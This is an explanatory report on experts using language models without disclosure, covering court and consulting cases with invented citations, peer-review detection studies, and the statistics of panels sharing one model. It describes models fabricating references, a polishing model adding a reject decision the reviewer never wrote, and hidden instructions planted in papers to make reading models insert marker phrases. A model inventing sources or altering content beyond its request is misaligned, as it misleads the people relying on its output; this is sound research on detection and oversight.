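# Detecting undisclosed language model assistance in supposedly independent expert judgments

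## What is undisclosed model assistance, and where does it matter?

Undisclosed model assistance is the use of a language model, such as ChatGPT, to produce or shape an expert judgment without telling the body that requested the judgment. The term applies whether or not a rule forbids such use. The expert may be a peer reviewer scoring a manuscript, a forecaster estimating the probability of an election result, a tester looking for faults in a system, or a consultant advising a ministry. Institutions often consult such experts separately so that one can catch another's mistake. If several of them use the same model without saying so, they may all make the same mistake, and the institution will take their agreement as confirmation.

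### Documented cases

The best-known cases came to light in much the same way: somebody looked up a reference and could not find it.

In late 2024 Minnesota's attorney general, defending a state law against election deepfakes, submitted a declaration by Jeff Hancock, a Stanford professor and expert on AI and misinformation. After the plaintiffs alleged that it contained fabricated material, Hancock admitted that two of the articles he cited did not exist and that he had named the wrong authors for a third. The law firm Dechert (2024) recounts his explanation that he wrote bullet points, asked OpenAI's model GPT-4o to draft paragraphs from them, and left the word "cite" where he meant to add a source later, and that the model filled the gaps. On 10 January 2025, in *Kohls v. Ellison*, Judge Laura Provinzino of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota excluded the declaration.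 She accepted that the mistake was innocent, but Hancock had signed under penalty of perjury, and she refused to consider a corrected version. She criticized experts who "abdicate their independent judgment" to ready-made answers, though she did not fault Hancock for using AI in research, and she suggested that lawyers may now have to ask their witnesses whether they used AI. She admitted the declaration of the state's other expert and, according to the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Ellison* case page, denied the plaintiffs' request for an injunction the same day.

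The discovery of errors in Deloitte's advice to the Australian government also began with a library search. The government had hired the firm to advise independently on whether the computer system behind its welfare compliance rules worked as intended. A journalist passed on an academic's list of errors in August 2025, according to letters released by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025). Deloitte had cited two books attributed to the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, who confirmed that neither existed, and an article attributed to Carolyn Adams that also appeared to be invented. Paoli (2025) reports that Deloitte's work also contained a made-up quotation from a court judgment.

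Deloitte gave its account in a letter that the Department of Finance (2025) later released. The client had agreed to a ChatGPT-based tool for analysing computer code. At the end of the project, Deloitte's staff also used ChatGPT and an in-house tool to shorten a summary of a court case and to complete and format the citations, which produced the errors. Deloitte wrote that it had told the client the cause. The client replied that nobody had mentioned generative AI, and demanded that Deloitte return the final instalment of A$97,587.11. CFO Dive reported that Deloitte repaid it, out of a contract worth about A$440,000. In October Deloitte (2025) apologised for failing to follow its own review and oversight processes. It maintains that the corrections changed none of its findings. If so, the undisclosed use affected the report's presentation but not its advice, though the client had only Deloitte's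 word for that.

The evidence of model use at KPMG is more indirect. In October 2025 the firm published a report on how companies use AI agents, meaning models that carry out tasks on their own. GPTZero, which sells detection software, checked the report's 45 references in June 2026 and judged five accurate, according to its *Chasing the Hallucinations*. Another 28 pointed to a real source but altered its title or got other details wrong, and 12 were too vague to trace. One case study said a Japanese railway used AI agents, citing a 2019 press release that does not mention AI. The Financial Times verified the errors, according to The Decoder's *KPMG fabricated AI case studies in a report designed to sell clients*. The Next Web's *KPMG pulled its AI report after UBS, the NHS, and others said* reports that UBS, the NHS, Swiss Federal Railways and Transport for London disputed what KPMG had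 written about them, and that the firm withdrew the report and began an investigation. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1563* (2026) notes that it is still unconfirmed which tool KPMG's writers used and for how much of the text.

In a Texas lawsuit over a factory explosion, the victims' lawyers found that an expert for the manufacturer 3M had used ChatGPT. CBS News' *Use of AI backfires on an expert witness at trial* (2026) quotes one of his prompts: "Show how 3M is 0% at fault". The lawyers claim that ChatGPT wrote more than 80% of his report. The assistance can also start with someone other than the expert. NWSidebar's *Federal Court Excludes Expert for AI ‘Hallucinated’ Citations* (2026) describes a Washington case in which a lawyer conceded that she had a role in preparing the expert reports and that two AI tools had generated the false citations, which the experts apparently never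 checked.

Cases like these are a skewed sample because invented references expose only experts who did not check them. An expert who used a model but checked every reference would not be caught this way, nor would one who gave only a probability or a score, which has no references to check.

### Wording, content and influence

Assistance covers very different kinds of help. A model can improve the wording of an expert's own points. It can supply the content, such as the points themselves, a score, a probability or a recommendation. It can also influence a judgment that the expert then writes unaided.

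Influence is the hardest of these to detect. Suppose a forecaster privately puts the chance of a ceasefire at 30%, asks a model, gets 60%, and submits 50% with a paragraph of reasons typed from scratch. The submission contains neither the model's text nor its number, but the forecast has moved 20 percentage points, in the same direction as the forecast of any colleague who asked the same question.

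Rules on model use tend to separate help with wording from help with content. EMNLP 2025, a language-processing conference, allowed reviewers to use models for paraphrasing, grammar and proofreading but not for the content of a review. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) offered two policies in 2026. Even the permissive one barred reviewers from asking a model for a paper's strengths and weaknesses, key points or an outline, according to Mao's *ICML 2026 Area Chair Experience*. A reviewer who asks a model for these and then writes the review alone has broken the rule, even though a human wrote every word of the review.

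In the documented cases, experts relied on models for content to different degrees. Hancock had his own points and took wording and references from the model. The Texas expert specified the conclusion in the prompt and asked the model for the argument, which is content.

### Five levels of assistance

Peer reviews can mix human and model writing in several ways. In *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026) sorted them into five levels. They started with 3,499 conference reviews that people wrote between 2013 and 2017, before language models could have helped, and had models produce versions of each kind for the same papers.

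A real comment from their collection, on a paper about generating natural-looking textures, illustrates the scale. The quotations in the first two rows are real, while the other three rows are hypothetical examples of how a comment on the same weakness would arise.

| Level | What the reviewer does | The comment on the paper's evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Fully human | Writes the whole review | "I do think the evaluation methods require more work" |
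| Polished | Writes the review, then asks a model to improve grammar, flow and clarity without showing it the paper | "While the evaluation methods could be strengthened", followed by a reassurance that the core contribution stands |
| Model text from human points | Notes key points and gives them to a model, with the paper, to elaborate | The reviewer notes "evaluation weak"; the model works out which comparisons are missing |
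| Generated, elaborate prompt | Gives a model the paper, the conference's guidelines and general advice on good reviewing | The model picks the weakness and, following the advice, proposes a remedy |
| Generated, basic prompt | Gives a model only the paper and the guidelines | Whether the review mentions evaluation at all depends on the model |

The middle level, where a model expands a reviewer's key points into a full review, is the contentious one. The key points in the dataset averaged 163 words and the finished reviews 679, and the model was also given the paper, so it may have added judgments of its own. A reviewer could still argue that the judgment is theirs and the model only turned it into prose. Saha and colleagues call these reviews mixed and count them as violations of a rule that permits only polishing.

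A reviewer who asks a model in good faith only to polish the wording of a review can end up submitting content that the model changed or added. Even in the texture example, the human reviewer wrote that other reviewers had raised the same concern about evaluation, and the polished excerpt omits this. An editor who read only the polished version would think the concern was new. In a worse case, the prompt asked for polishing but did not explicitly tell the model to preserve the content. The reviewer had praised a paper's results, asked how the authors trained one component, and suggested an application. The polished version opened with a decision to reject, called for more ablation studies (experiments that remove one part of a system at a time), and questioned a design choice that the reviewer's excerpt never mentions. Models also added material when the paper was attached or the word limit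 was longer than the draft.

The levels describe where the text came from, not whether a model influenced the reviewer's judgment. A reviewer who reads a model's critique and then types every word of the review belongs in the top row of the table, along with reviewers who never used a model.

### What independence is for

An editor sends a manuscript to several reviewers because each will miss something. When two reviewers separately object to the same proof, the editor has more reason to worry than when one does. If both objections came from the same model, they should count as one. The aims of ICML's *LLM Policy* include keeping human assessment as a crucial part of reviewing and meeting reviewers "where they are" in their use of AI, and these two aims are in tension.

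Forecasting panels depend on independence because an organiser averages the members' probabilities. A guess that is too high offsets one that is too low, provided the errors are not all in the same direction.

A red team is a group of people paid to find a system's faults. Their findings are combined into one list rather than averaged, so the team is most useful when its members try different things. Ten testers who take their ideas from one model will repeat many of the same tests, and they can all miss an important fault.

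The word "independent" has two meanings when applied to advisory bodies. It often means that the adviser has no stake in the answer, which is what the Australian government meant when it wanted an independent review of its own system. It can also mean that the adviser reached a view separately from everyone else the institution consults. A consultant with no stake in the answer can still lack this second kind of independence, for example if officials check the consultant's report with the same model that helped write it.

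Breaking a rule and losing independence therefore need separate treatment. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that ICML rejected 497 papers in 2026 because 398 reviewers connected with them had violated its rules on model use. Some violations do not affect independence. A reviewer who agreed to use no model and then let one correct some grammar would break the agreement without making the panel any less independent. Reviewers can also lose independence while following the rules. The International Conference on Learning Representations let its 2026 reviewers use models as long as they disclosed it. Three reviewers could comply by disclosing that they had all asked the same model what is wrong with a paper, but they would still not be giving three separate opinions. Disclosure would at least let the editor know to discount their agreement, which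 is the main thing undisclosed assistance prevents.

### Measuring a test, and measuring a panel

Any method for finding model-written judgments makes two kinds of mistake, and how much they matter depends on the pool. Suppose a conference receives 1,000 reviews, of which models wrote 100. The base rate, the share of model-written judgments in the pool, is 10%. A detector is a program that estimates from a text alone whether a model wrote it. If a detector flags 90 of the 100 model-written reviews, its true positive rate is 90%. If it also flags 27 of the other 900, its false positive rate is 3%.

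The detector has now flagged 117 of the conference's reviews, and 27 of those flags, nearly a quarter, are false accusations. If models had written only 10 of the 1,000 reviews, the same detector would catch 9 and wrongly flag about 30, so more than three quarters of its accusations would be false. Larger pools also produce more wrongful accusations. Saha and colleagues point out that NeurIPS, another machine-learning conference, received over 75,000 reviews in 2025, where a false positive rate of 3% could mean 2,250 wrongful accusations. That figure is an upper bound because it assumes that no model wrote any of the reviews.

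Both rates also depend on which uses of a model count as acceptable. This report counts a review as human-written if a person wrote its content and a model only polished the wording, so flagging such a review is a false positive. Under a total ban on models, the same flag would be correct.

Error correlation, which describes the panel rather than the test, measures how far two judges tend to be wrong on the same questions and in the same direction, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). Suppose two analysts estimate the cost of four projects. The first is 10 million too high on projects one and two and 10 million too low on three and four. The second is 10 million too high on one and three and 10 million too low on two and four. Their error correlation is 0, and averaging their estimates removes the error on two of the four projects. If the second analyst had made the same errors as the first,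 the correlation would be 1 and the average would be no better than either estimate. Shared errors are stronger evidence than agreement alone that two judges are not independent, because two good judges agree whenever both are right.

An overseer who cannot count on an invented reference can use four other kinds of evidence. Writing style is mainly evidence about the wording. To check the content, the overseer can give the expert's task to a model and compare the expert's judgment with the model's response, called a reference answer. The third kind, planted markers and work records, is evidence about the process. A planted marker is a randomly chosen phrase that any model reading a document is told, in a hidden instruction, to include in its output. Work records, such as drafts and saved prompts, can show how a judgment was reached. Shared errors can in principle also reveal a model's influence,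 because a mistake taken from a model remains even when the expert writes every word.

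## How common is it?

Nobody can count undisclosed model assistance directly, because usually only the person who used the model knows. Researchers infer it from the wording of submitted text, ask people anonymously, or set traps to detect it, and their results differ widely even for a single event. *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* (Liang, Izzo and colleagues, 2024) estimated that a model had written or substantially changed 10.6% of the sentences in reviews for the 2024 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). *Detecting AI-Generated Content in Academic Peer Reviews* (Shen and Wang, 2026) classed 7.3% of a sample of the reviews as AI-generated. Latona and colleagues found some AI assistance in at least 15.8% of the reviews, according to *Detecting LLM-generated peer reviews*.

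All of these estimates could be right, because they measure different things. If a model rewrote one paragraph of a review, Liang and colleagues would count that paragraph's sentences, Latona and colleagues would count the whole review, and Shen and Wang would probably count nothing.

### Estimating a share without judging any one review

Liang and colleagues use word frequencies to estimate roughly how much of a body of reviews a model wrote, without deciding whether any particular review came from one. Models use certain adjectives far more often than human reviewers do, and those adjectives suddenly became common. In ICLR's 2024 reviews, a sentence was almost 35 times as likely as before to contain "meticulous" and almost 10 times as likely to contain "commendable".

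An example with one word and invented numbers illustrates the idea. Suppose people use "commendable" in 1 of every 1,000 sentences, a model uses it in 30, and this year's reviews contain it in 4. That rate would fit a model having written about 10% of the sentences. In 1,000 sentences, the 900 written by people would contain the word about 0.9 times and the 100 written by a model would contain it 3 times, for a total of 3.9.

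The real method uses all adjectives at once, leaving out technical terms:

1. Collect reviews that people must have written, here from ICLR 2018 to 2022, before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Give a model the reviewed papers and the reviewing instructions, and have it write reviews too.
2. For each adjective $t$, work out $p(t)$, the share of human sentences that contain it, and $q(t)$, the share of model sentences that do. The probability that a person would write a sentence $x$ with exactly its adjectives is then roughly $P(x) = \prod_{t \in x} p(t) \prod_{t \notin x} (1 - p(t))$. The corresponding probability for a model, $Q(x)$, uses $q$ in place of $p$.
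3. Treat the new reviews as a mixture in which a share $\alpha$ of the sentences comes from a model. Each sentence then has probability $(1-\alpha)P(x) + \alpha Q(x)$.
4. Find the $\alpha$ that makes the whole body of reviews most probable, which means maximising $\sum_i \log\left((1-\alpha)P(x_i) + \alpha Q(x_i)\right)$.

To test the method, Liang and colleagues mixed old human reviews with model-written ones in known proportions. The estimates were off by less than 2.4 percentage points. They then applied it to reviews written for four conferences in the first year or so after ChatGPT's release. The estimated share rose from 1.6% to 10.6% at ICLR, from 1.9% to 9.1% at NeurIPS, and from 2.4% to 6.5% at CoRL, a robotics conference. The earlier figures are essentially the method's error, since those reviews predate ChatGPT. EMNLP had the highest share, 16.9%, but no earlier reviews for comparison.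 The share did not rise significantly in 15 Nature group journals.

These figures are now out of date, but what they count is clearer than with most such figures. When the researchers had ChatGPT correct only typos and grammar in human reviews, the estimate barely moved. When they had it expand a reviewer's bullet points into full text, the estimate rose accordingly. So the 6.5% to 16.9% range largely excludes light proofreading but includes reviews in which a model wrote up the reviewer's own points.

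The method cannot determine whether a model wrote any of a particular review. In the invented example, people wrote nearly a quarter of the sentences containing "commendable", and 97 of every 100 model-written sentences do not contain the word. Such errors largely cancel out over tens of thousands of reviews, but not within one review. The estimate also cannot distinguish a conference where a tenth of the reviewers pasted in whole model-written reviews from one where every reviewer let a model write a tenth of the text.

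Liang and colleagues could still compare groups of reviews. The estimated share was higher in reviews submitted within three days of the deadline, in reviews by people who reported low confidence, and in reviews by people who took less part in the later discussion. It was also higher in the reviews that most resembled the others of the same paper. One would expect this if models were making reviewers less independent, but similar wording could produce the same pattern even if the reviewers' judgments differed.

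### Counting reviews with a detector

The more obvious approach is to run a detector on each review and count the flags. Shen and Wang trained one on reviews from 2021, half written by humans and half by a DeepSeek model. They applied it, unchanged, to the reviews of about 500 papers a year from ICLR and from the journal *Nature Communications*, though the journal's sample came to only 287 to 460 reviews a year.

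| Year | ICLR reviews classed as AI-generated | *Nature Communications* reviews classed as AI-generated |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 0.1% | 0% |
| 2023 | 0% | 0.3% |
| 2024 | 7.3% | 1.7% |
| 2025 | 20.0% | 12.3% |

The near-zero figures for 2022 and 2023 suggest that the detector rarely flags human writing. They also fit the finding that the Nature journals showed no early rise. At *Nature Communications*, the sharpest increase came between the third and fourth quarters of 2024, after Liang and colleagues had published.

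The detector's miss rate for model-written reviews is less certain. The artificial reviews it was trained on came from one model and one prompt. It separated human from artificial reviews perfectly in the 2021 data, but perhaps only because the artificial ones were easy to spot. Shen and Wang think their percentages probably understate AI-assisted reviewing, because a review that mixes human and model work may pass as human.

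Pangram, a company that sells detection software, analysed all the reviews for the ICLR 2026 conference after a researcher offered a bounty for doing so. *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* (Emi, 2025) reports that the company's detector classed 15,899 reviews, or 21%, as fully AI-generated and found some AI involvement in more than half. *Nature* also reported these figures, but they came from Pangram's analysis.

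Pangram's detector sorts text into five grades, from fully human to fully generated. When the company tested it on ICLR's 2022 reviews, it wrongly classed about 1 in 1,000 as lightly edited by AI and none as fully generated. This is good evidence that the 21% contains few reviews that people wrote without help. It is weaker evidence about reviews graded between the two extremes, because nobody was polishing reviews with ChatGPT in 2022, so the test didn't cover reviews with human content and AI-polished wording.

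Shen and Wang's 20% for 2025 and Pangram's 21% for 2026 come from detectors too different to show whether the practice has levelled off. Pangram's count also does not separate reviewers who disclosed their use, as ICLR required, from those who did not, so it does not measure how common undisclosed assistance is.

### What reviewers admit

The best evidence on rule-breaking comes from ICML, which banned reviewers from using language models in 2025 and offered two rules in 2026. The conservative rule prohibited using models at any stage, except for inadvertent use through tools such as web search or grammar checkers. The permissive rule let reviewers use a model to understand the paper, find related work and polish the finished review, but not to judge the paper. In ICML's example workflow, the reviewer discusses the paper with a model, writes down the strengths, weaknesses and overall judgment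 without it, and then uses the model again only to polish the review.

The organisers surveyed past reviewers before settling on this policy, and about 70% said they were likely to polish reviews with a model (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2025, *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews*). The organisers therefore allowed polishing, although they knew it would stop them from using certain detection tools to enforce the permissive rule.

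Authors could insist on the ban for their own paper, and did so for 29.4% of papers. Reviewers stated a preference, and half of them were content with either rule. The people who broke the ban had agreed to it, and Agarwal and colleagues reported in their later statement on violations that nobody who strongly preferred the permissive rule was placed under the ban.

*Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports an anonymous survey of the conference's reviewers and the area chairs who supervise them. The survey took place in July 2026, after the conference had made its decisions, and drew 1,486 responses. Of 732 reviewers who said they had worked under the ban, 165 (22.5%) admitted using a model. Of 425 under the permissive rule, 155 (36.5%) admitted at least one forbidden use. About 24% of the permissive group said they had used a model to brainstorm feedback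 or questions, 16% to draft an outline or part of the review, and 15% to identify strengths or weaknesses.

The 36.5% figure matters more for a panel's independence because it covers people who used a model for content, while the 22.5% includes people who broke the ban only to polish their English. Among all reviewers who used a model, polishing was the most common purpose (74%), followed by understanding the paper (67%).

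The line between permitted and forbidden use was also unclear. About 41% of the permissive group had asked a model to check a paper's technical correctness, a use the rule did not mention. Those who admitted to inappropriate or doubtful use often blamed their workload or said they had not known what was allowed. One respondent may sometimes have been "influenced by the LLM to change the final judgment".

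### Why ICML's figures disagree

Kim and colleagues also ran samples of the reviews through Pangram's detector, and the conference had planted markers in the papers. The results seem contradictory at first.

| Measure | Under the ban | Under the permissive rule |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews containing the planted markers | 1.5% | 2.9% |
| Surveyed reviewers who admitted any use of a model | 22.5% | 91.5% |
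| Surveyed reviewers who admitted a forbidden use | 22.5% | 36.5% |
| Reviews that Pangram classed as human-written, by the paper's rule | 52.2% | 37.0% |
| The same, by the reviewer's rule, where chance decided the rule | 48.2% | 35.4% |

Part of the disagreement comes from what each figure counts. The markers exposed 795 reviews by people under the ban, which is about 1% of all the reviews ICML received but 1.5% of the roughly 53,000 reviews under the ban. The survey counted people rather than reviews, and the 795 reviews came from 506 people, about 4.5% of everyone under the ban. The survey also excluded reviewers whom the conference had already caught. Adding them back would raise the 22.5% to about 26%, if the people who responded were typical of the rest.

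That still leaves a wide gap between 4.5% and 26%, and the most likely explanation is assistance that leaves no marker. A marker appears only if the reviewer gives a model the conference's PDF, the model follows the hidden instruction, and the reviewer keeps the resulting phrases. Reviewers who paste in only a draft of their review for polishing never give the model the instruction, and those who ask for an explanation of a theorem have no reason to copy the answer into the review. Agarwal and colleagues warned that the method may catch only the most careless uses.

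The permissive group offers a rough check on this, because its members had little reason to hide permitted use. More than nine in ten said they had used a model, but the markers appeared in 2.9% of the reviews. Pangram's detector also missed many cases, classing more than a third of the reviews in this group as human-written. Some of these reviewers may have used a model for one paper and not another, but many probably used it in ways that did not affect the wording.

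Under the ban, the discrepancy is reversed. Pangram's detector classed about half the reviews as generated or mixed, while fewer than a quarter of the surveyed reviewers admitted using a model. Some rule-breakers presumably did not answer, or did not answer truthfully. Only about 7% of ICML's reviewers took part, and conscientious reviewers were overrepresented, since 41% of respondents had won the conference's top reviewing award, compared with 25% of all reviewers. Kim and colleagues reweighted the answers to correct for this, which changed the figures only to 23.3% and 35.9%, but reweighting cannot correct for people who did not take part because they had something to hide.

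Detector error could also explain some of the difference. Saha and colleagues found that detectors often classify polished human reviews as model-written, and the ban allowed grammar checkers, some of which now run on language models. A reviewer who followed the rule could therefore have produced a review that Pangram's detector labeled mixed. At least a fifth of the reviewers under the ban probably broke it, but these data are not enough to determine whether the true share is closer to a quarter or a half.

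The effect of the ban is easier to establish than the level of use. Kim and colleagues compared reviewers who would have accepted either rule and whom the conference had randomly assigned to one. Pangram classed 48.2% of reviews as human-written in the group under the ban and 35.4% in the other group. Because assignment was random, the 13-point difference must come mostly from the ban, which reduced the use of models but did not come close to ending it.

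Outside machine learning, more than half of some 1,600 researchers surveyed by the publisher Frontiers said they had used AI for peer review, according to NISO's *New Report Highlights Growth in Use of AI by Peer Reviewers* (2026). The share was 77% in China and 31% in North America. UKSG's *How is AI used in peer review?* reports that editing for grammar and flow is the most common use, and that 13% of reviewers say they upload whole manuscripts to a chatbot. Such surveys count someone who has used a model only once as a user, so they are weak evidence of how many reviews involved one.

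### Paid workers and survey respondents

Researchers can record what people do while they complete small online tasks for pay, though these workers are not usually experts. In July 2023 Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, had 168 workers on Prolific, a recruitment platform for research, summarise medical abstracts. Using a classifier, they estimated that a language model wrote 33% to 35% of the summaries.

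In a second experiment, with 720 workers, the measured rate of use depended heavily on the method. Among workers who faced no restrictions, the classifier estimated use at 27.6%, 15.8% admitted using ChatGPT when asked, and 10.9% left direct signs, such as finishing implausibly fast or pasting in leftovers from ChatGPT's web page. Across the whole experiment, 31 workers left such signs, and only 11 of them admitted using ChatGPT. ICML's survey was anonymous, so nobody can compare individual respondents' answers with signs of use.

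In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) recorded copying and pasting during a short opinion survey about drones and privacy in the summer of 2025. They suspected respondents of using a language model if they copied survey text and pasted in a passage from elsewhere, pasted at least as many times as there were open questions, or admitted using a model. By these criteria, they suspected 8% of respondents on Prolific and 83.7% on Amazon's Mechanical Turk.

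Each group had only about 50 people, so the 8% on Prolific is four respondents. On Mechanical Turk, 41% of respondents connected from closely related internet addresses, which suggests that some accounts belonged to the same operation. No Prolific respondent admitted using a model, though they were told that the answer would not affect their pay. The fall on Prolific from a third in 2023 to 8% in 2025 is not evidence of a decline, because the 2023 task, summarising a medical abstract, was far more tempting to hand to a model than the 2025 task, giving an opinion about drones.

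In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026), 44 of 100 researchers who had gathered free-text answers from online workers reported seeing model-written ones. The most experienced researchers were more likely to report this than those with a year or two of experience. Workers may have used models far more often than researchers noticed. Among the specialists themselves, 9 of the 155 researchers who took part (5.8%) said they had used generative AI to fill in parts of the survey, which had not asked them to avoid it.

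### Experts whom nobody has counted

No one appears to have measured undisclosed AI use among most of the experts whom institutions consult. Of these experts, grant reviewers are the most similar to peer reviewers. DORA (2026), an initiative to reform research assessment, reports that most funders explicitly forbid grant reviewers to put any part of an application into an AI system, but it gives no figure for how many do so anyway. ICML's experience under a similar ban suggests that the number is not negligible, though grant reviewers may behave differently because their panels are smaller and often confidential.

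There is one large survey of professional work in general, by Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025), with 48,340 respondents. According to Kim and colleagues' summary, roughly half the employees in it said they had used AI in ways that broke their organisation's rules, and more than half had concealed their use and presented AI output as their own work. The survey shows that concealment is common in everyday work, but not how common it is when a client has paid for an independent opinion.

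No comparable count seems to exist for forecasters, red teamers, expert witnesses or government advisers.

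## How much does a panel lose when its members consult the same model?

If ten experts ask the same model and each moves halfway towards its answer, their average can be about as reliable as that of four experts working independently. The loss depends on how alike their errors become. Statisticians express it as an effective number of judges, the number of independent judges whose average would be as reliable as the panel's.

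### The effective number of judges

Suppose $n$ judges estimate the costs of a series of projects. No judge's estimates are systematically too high or too low, every judge's errors have the same variance $\sigma^2$ (the average squared error), and the errors of any two judges have the same correlation $r$.

The panel's error is the average of the individual errors. Its variance collects $n$ terms for the judges taken singly and $n(n-1)$ terms for the judges taken in pairs:

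$$\frac{1}{n^2}\left[n\sigma^2 + n(n-1)r\sigma^2\right] = \frac{\sigma^2\left[1+(n-1)r\right]}{n}$$

The average of $m$ independent judges has variance $\sigma^2/m$. Setting the two equal gives the effective number:

$$m = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

Ten judges whose errors correlate at 0.2 are worth 10/2.8, or about 3.6, independent judges. At a correlation of 0.77, they are worth 10/7.93, or about 1.3. Recruiting more people does little, because the panel's effective number never exceeds $1/r$, where $r$ is the correlation. That limit is 5 at a correlation of 0.2 and about 1.3 at 0.77, so at the higher correlation ten judges have nearly reached it.

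The result comes from *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985), which concentrated on jointly normal errors and found the upper limits "remarkably low". *Why Are Experts Correlated?* (Broomell and Budescu) restates the formula with its assumption that every pair of experts is equally correlated. The variance of a simple average does not depend on the errors being normal. If the correlations differ from pair to pair, their mean can replace $r$, provided the judges are equally accurate.

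The assumption that no judge's estimates are systematically too high or too low matters more. If a model prices every project 10 million too low and all the judges adopt its prices, the panel's average will be 10 million too low, however many judges it has. A correlation measures how errors vary together from one project to the next, so it misses a constant error. The formula also applies only to averages, so it does not predict how often a majority vote will be right or how many faults a red team will find.

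Experts' errors are correlated even when nobody uses a model. Broomell and Budescu quote the statistician Robert Winkler's 1981 explanation that experts share training and data and "may use similar aids (e.g., statistical procedures)". A language model is another such aid. Broomell and Budescu also cite correlations between experts of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine and higher in sports forecasting, but these are correlations between judgments, not errors, so they do not belong in the formula. In *Wisdom or Madness*, Cooke (2025) compared experts' forecasts with outcomes and found only modest dependence between experts in how close their central estimates came.

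*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) offers a rough baseline for non-experts. In its data, 100 people answered each question about what a short text implies. Ten human annotators were worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent ones, which corresponds to an error correlation of about 0.08 to 0.16. The estimate may be too high because it treats the annotators as interchangeable and their own majority defined the right answer. Even so, it suggests that a panel of ten people may be worth only about five independent members even when none of them consults a language model.

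### Influence without copying

A model can lower the effective number without writing a word of anyone's submission. Let each expert's own error have variance 1, let the model's error have variance 1 too, and let all these errors be independent. Each expert then gives weight $w$ to the model's answer and $1-w$ to their own view. The experts' own errors partly cancel in the average, but the model's error is the same in every submission and does not cancel at all. The average of $n$ experts therefore has error variance

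$$\frac{(1-w)^2}{n} + w^2$$

With ten experts and a weight of one half, this is 0.025 + 0.25 = 0.275, compared with 0.1 if nobody had asked the model.

| Weight on the model | Error variance of the average of ten experts | Number of unaided experts who would do as well |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 0.091 | 11 |
| 0.2 | 0.104 | 9.6 |
| 0.3 | 0.139 | 7.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.275 | 3.6 |
| 0.65 | 0.435 | 2.3 |
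| 1 | 1.000 | 1 |

A little influence from the model helps a panel of ten because it adds an eleventh opinion. The best weight for each of $n$ experts to give the model is $1/(n+1)$, or 9% for a panel of ten. Above $2/(n+1)$, or 18%, the panel is less accurate than it would be without the model, and adding experts cannot make up for the model's error. A hundred experts who each give the model half the weight are together no more accurate than four unaided ones.

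The experts have no reason to notice. Each one who averages their own estimate with an equally good, independent one halves their own error variance, from 1 to 0.5. Had the ten consulted ten different colleagues of the same quality, the panel's variance would have fallen to 0.05. The damage comes from everyone choosing the same adviser. (A model much more accurate than the experts could repay the lost independence.)

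The organiser may not notice the loss, because the experts' submissions now cluster around the model's answer and the panel looks more certain than before. The variance between submissions falls from 1 to 0.25. An organiser who used that spread to estimate the error variance of the average of ten submissions would get 0.25/10, or 0.025. The true figure is 0.275, eleven times as large.

A panel loses less when it is small or when only some of its members consult the model. If three reviewers all move their judgments halfway to the model's, their average is exactly as accurate as if none had consulted it, though their agreement still misleads the editor. A panel of ten also loses no accuracy if only three members do this. If five do, the panel is worth eight unaided experts. About a quarter of reviewers admitted using a model under ICML's ban, and at that rate a panel of ten would lose little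 accuracy. Under the permissive rule, nine in ten used one, and at that rate the panel could lose most of its independence, but only if the model influenced the reviewers' judgments and not just their grammar.

To estimate $w$ in practice, researchers ask people for an answer, show them advice and let them revise. The weight of advice is the distance they moved divided by the distance between their initial answer and the advice. The forecaster in the earlier ceasefire example, who moved from 30% to 50% after a model suggested 60%, has a weight of advice of 0.67. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), on AI assistance in pathology, notes that a weight of about 50% is generally rational when the advice is well meant and independent of one's own estimate. That is good guidance for a person deciding alone, but it is far above the 18% limit for a panel of ten who share an adviser.

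In a forecasting experiment, *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) found that participants gave advice a weight of 0.65 when it came from an enterprise AI system, 0.55 from a personal one and 0.55 from a human expert. A measure closer to the definition above gave lower weights of 0.41 for personal AI and 0.44 for the human expert. If ten experts consulted the same model and weighted its advice as these participants weighted personal AI, they would together be worth between three and five unaided experts. Participants gave the human expert about as much weight as the personal AI, so the loss does not require special deference to machines.

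The evidence on physicians comes from multiple-choice questions, where nobody can move partway toward the model's answer. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 physicians answer 16 dermatology questions each. The physicians first answered alone, then saw the answer of a model-based assistant called CORA, with the sources it cited, and could change their minds. When they were wrong and CORA was right, they adopted its answer 64.3% of the time. They were selective about when to follow CORA, and their accuracy rose overall, but when they were right and CORA was wrong, they still gave up their correct answer in 17 of 48 cases (35.4%).

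Physicians who thought that a cited source supported CORA's wrong answer abandoned their own correct one in 15 of 23 cases, compared with 2 of 25 for those who saw no such support. The numbers are small. The physicians also rated the support themselves, so some feature of the questions may have made both the source and the wrong answer look convincing. If the 15-in-23 rate held for three physicians deciding separately, a wrong answer that seemed well supported would win over at least two of them, and so a majority, about 72% of the time.

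### Several checks, one blind spot

Besides averaging opinions, institutions use layered oversight, in which several checks, in sequence or in parallel, are each meant to catch what the others miss. A ministry might have a consultant assess a new system, an official review the assessment and an outside auditor examine both. If each of the three misses 10% of serious faults and their misses are independent, the probability that all three will miss a serious fault is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%.

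Now suppose that 30% of each check's misses have a common cause, such as a type of fault that the same model fails to recognise, and that all three people rely on that model. Reliability engineers call this a common-cause failure, one fault that defeats several checks at once. The beta-factor model, their simplest way to allow for it, splits each check's miss rate $q$ into a common share $\beta$ and an independent remainder. With $k$ checks, the chance that a fault escapes them all is approximately

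$$\beta q + \left[(1-\beta)q\right]^k$$

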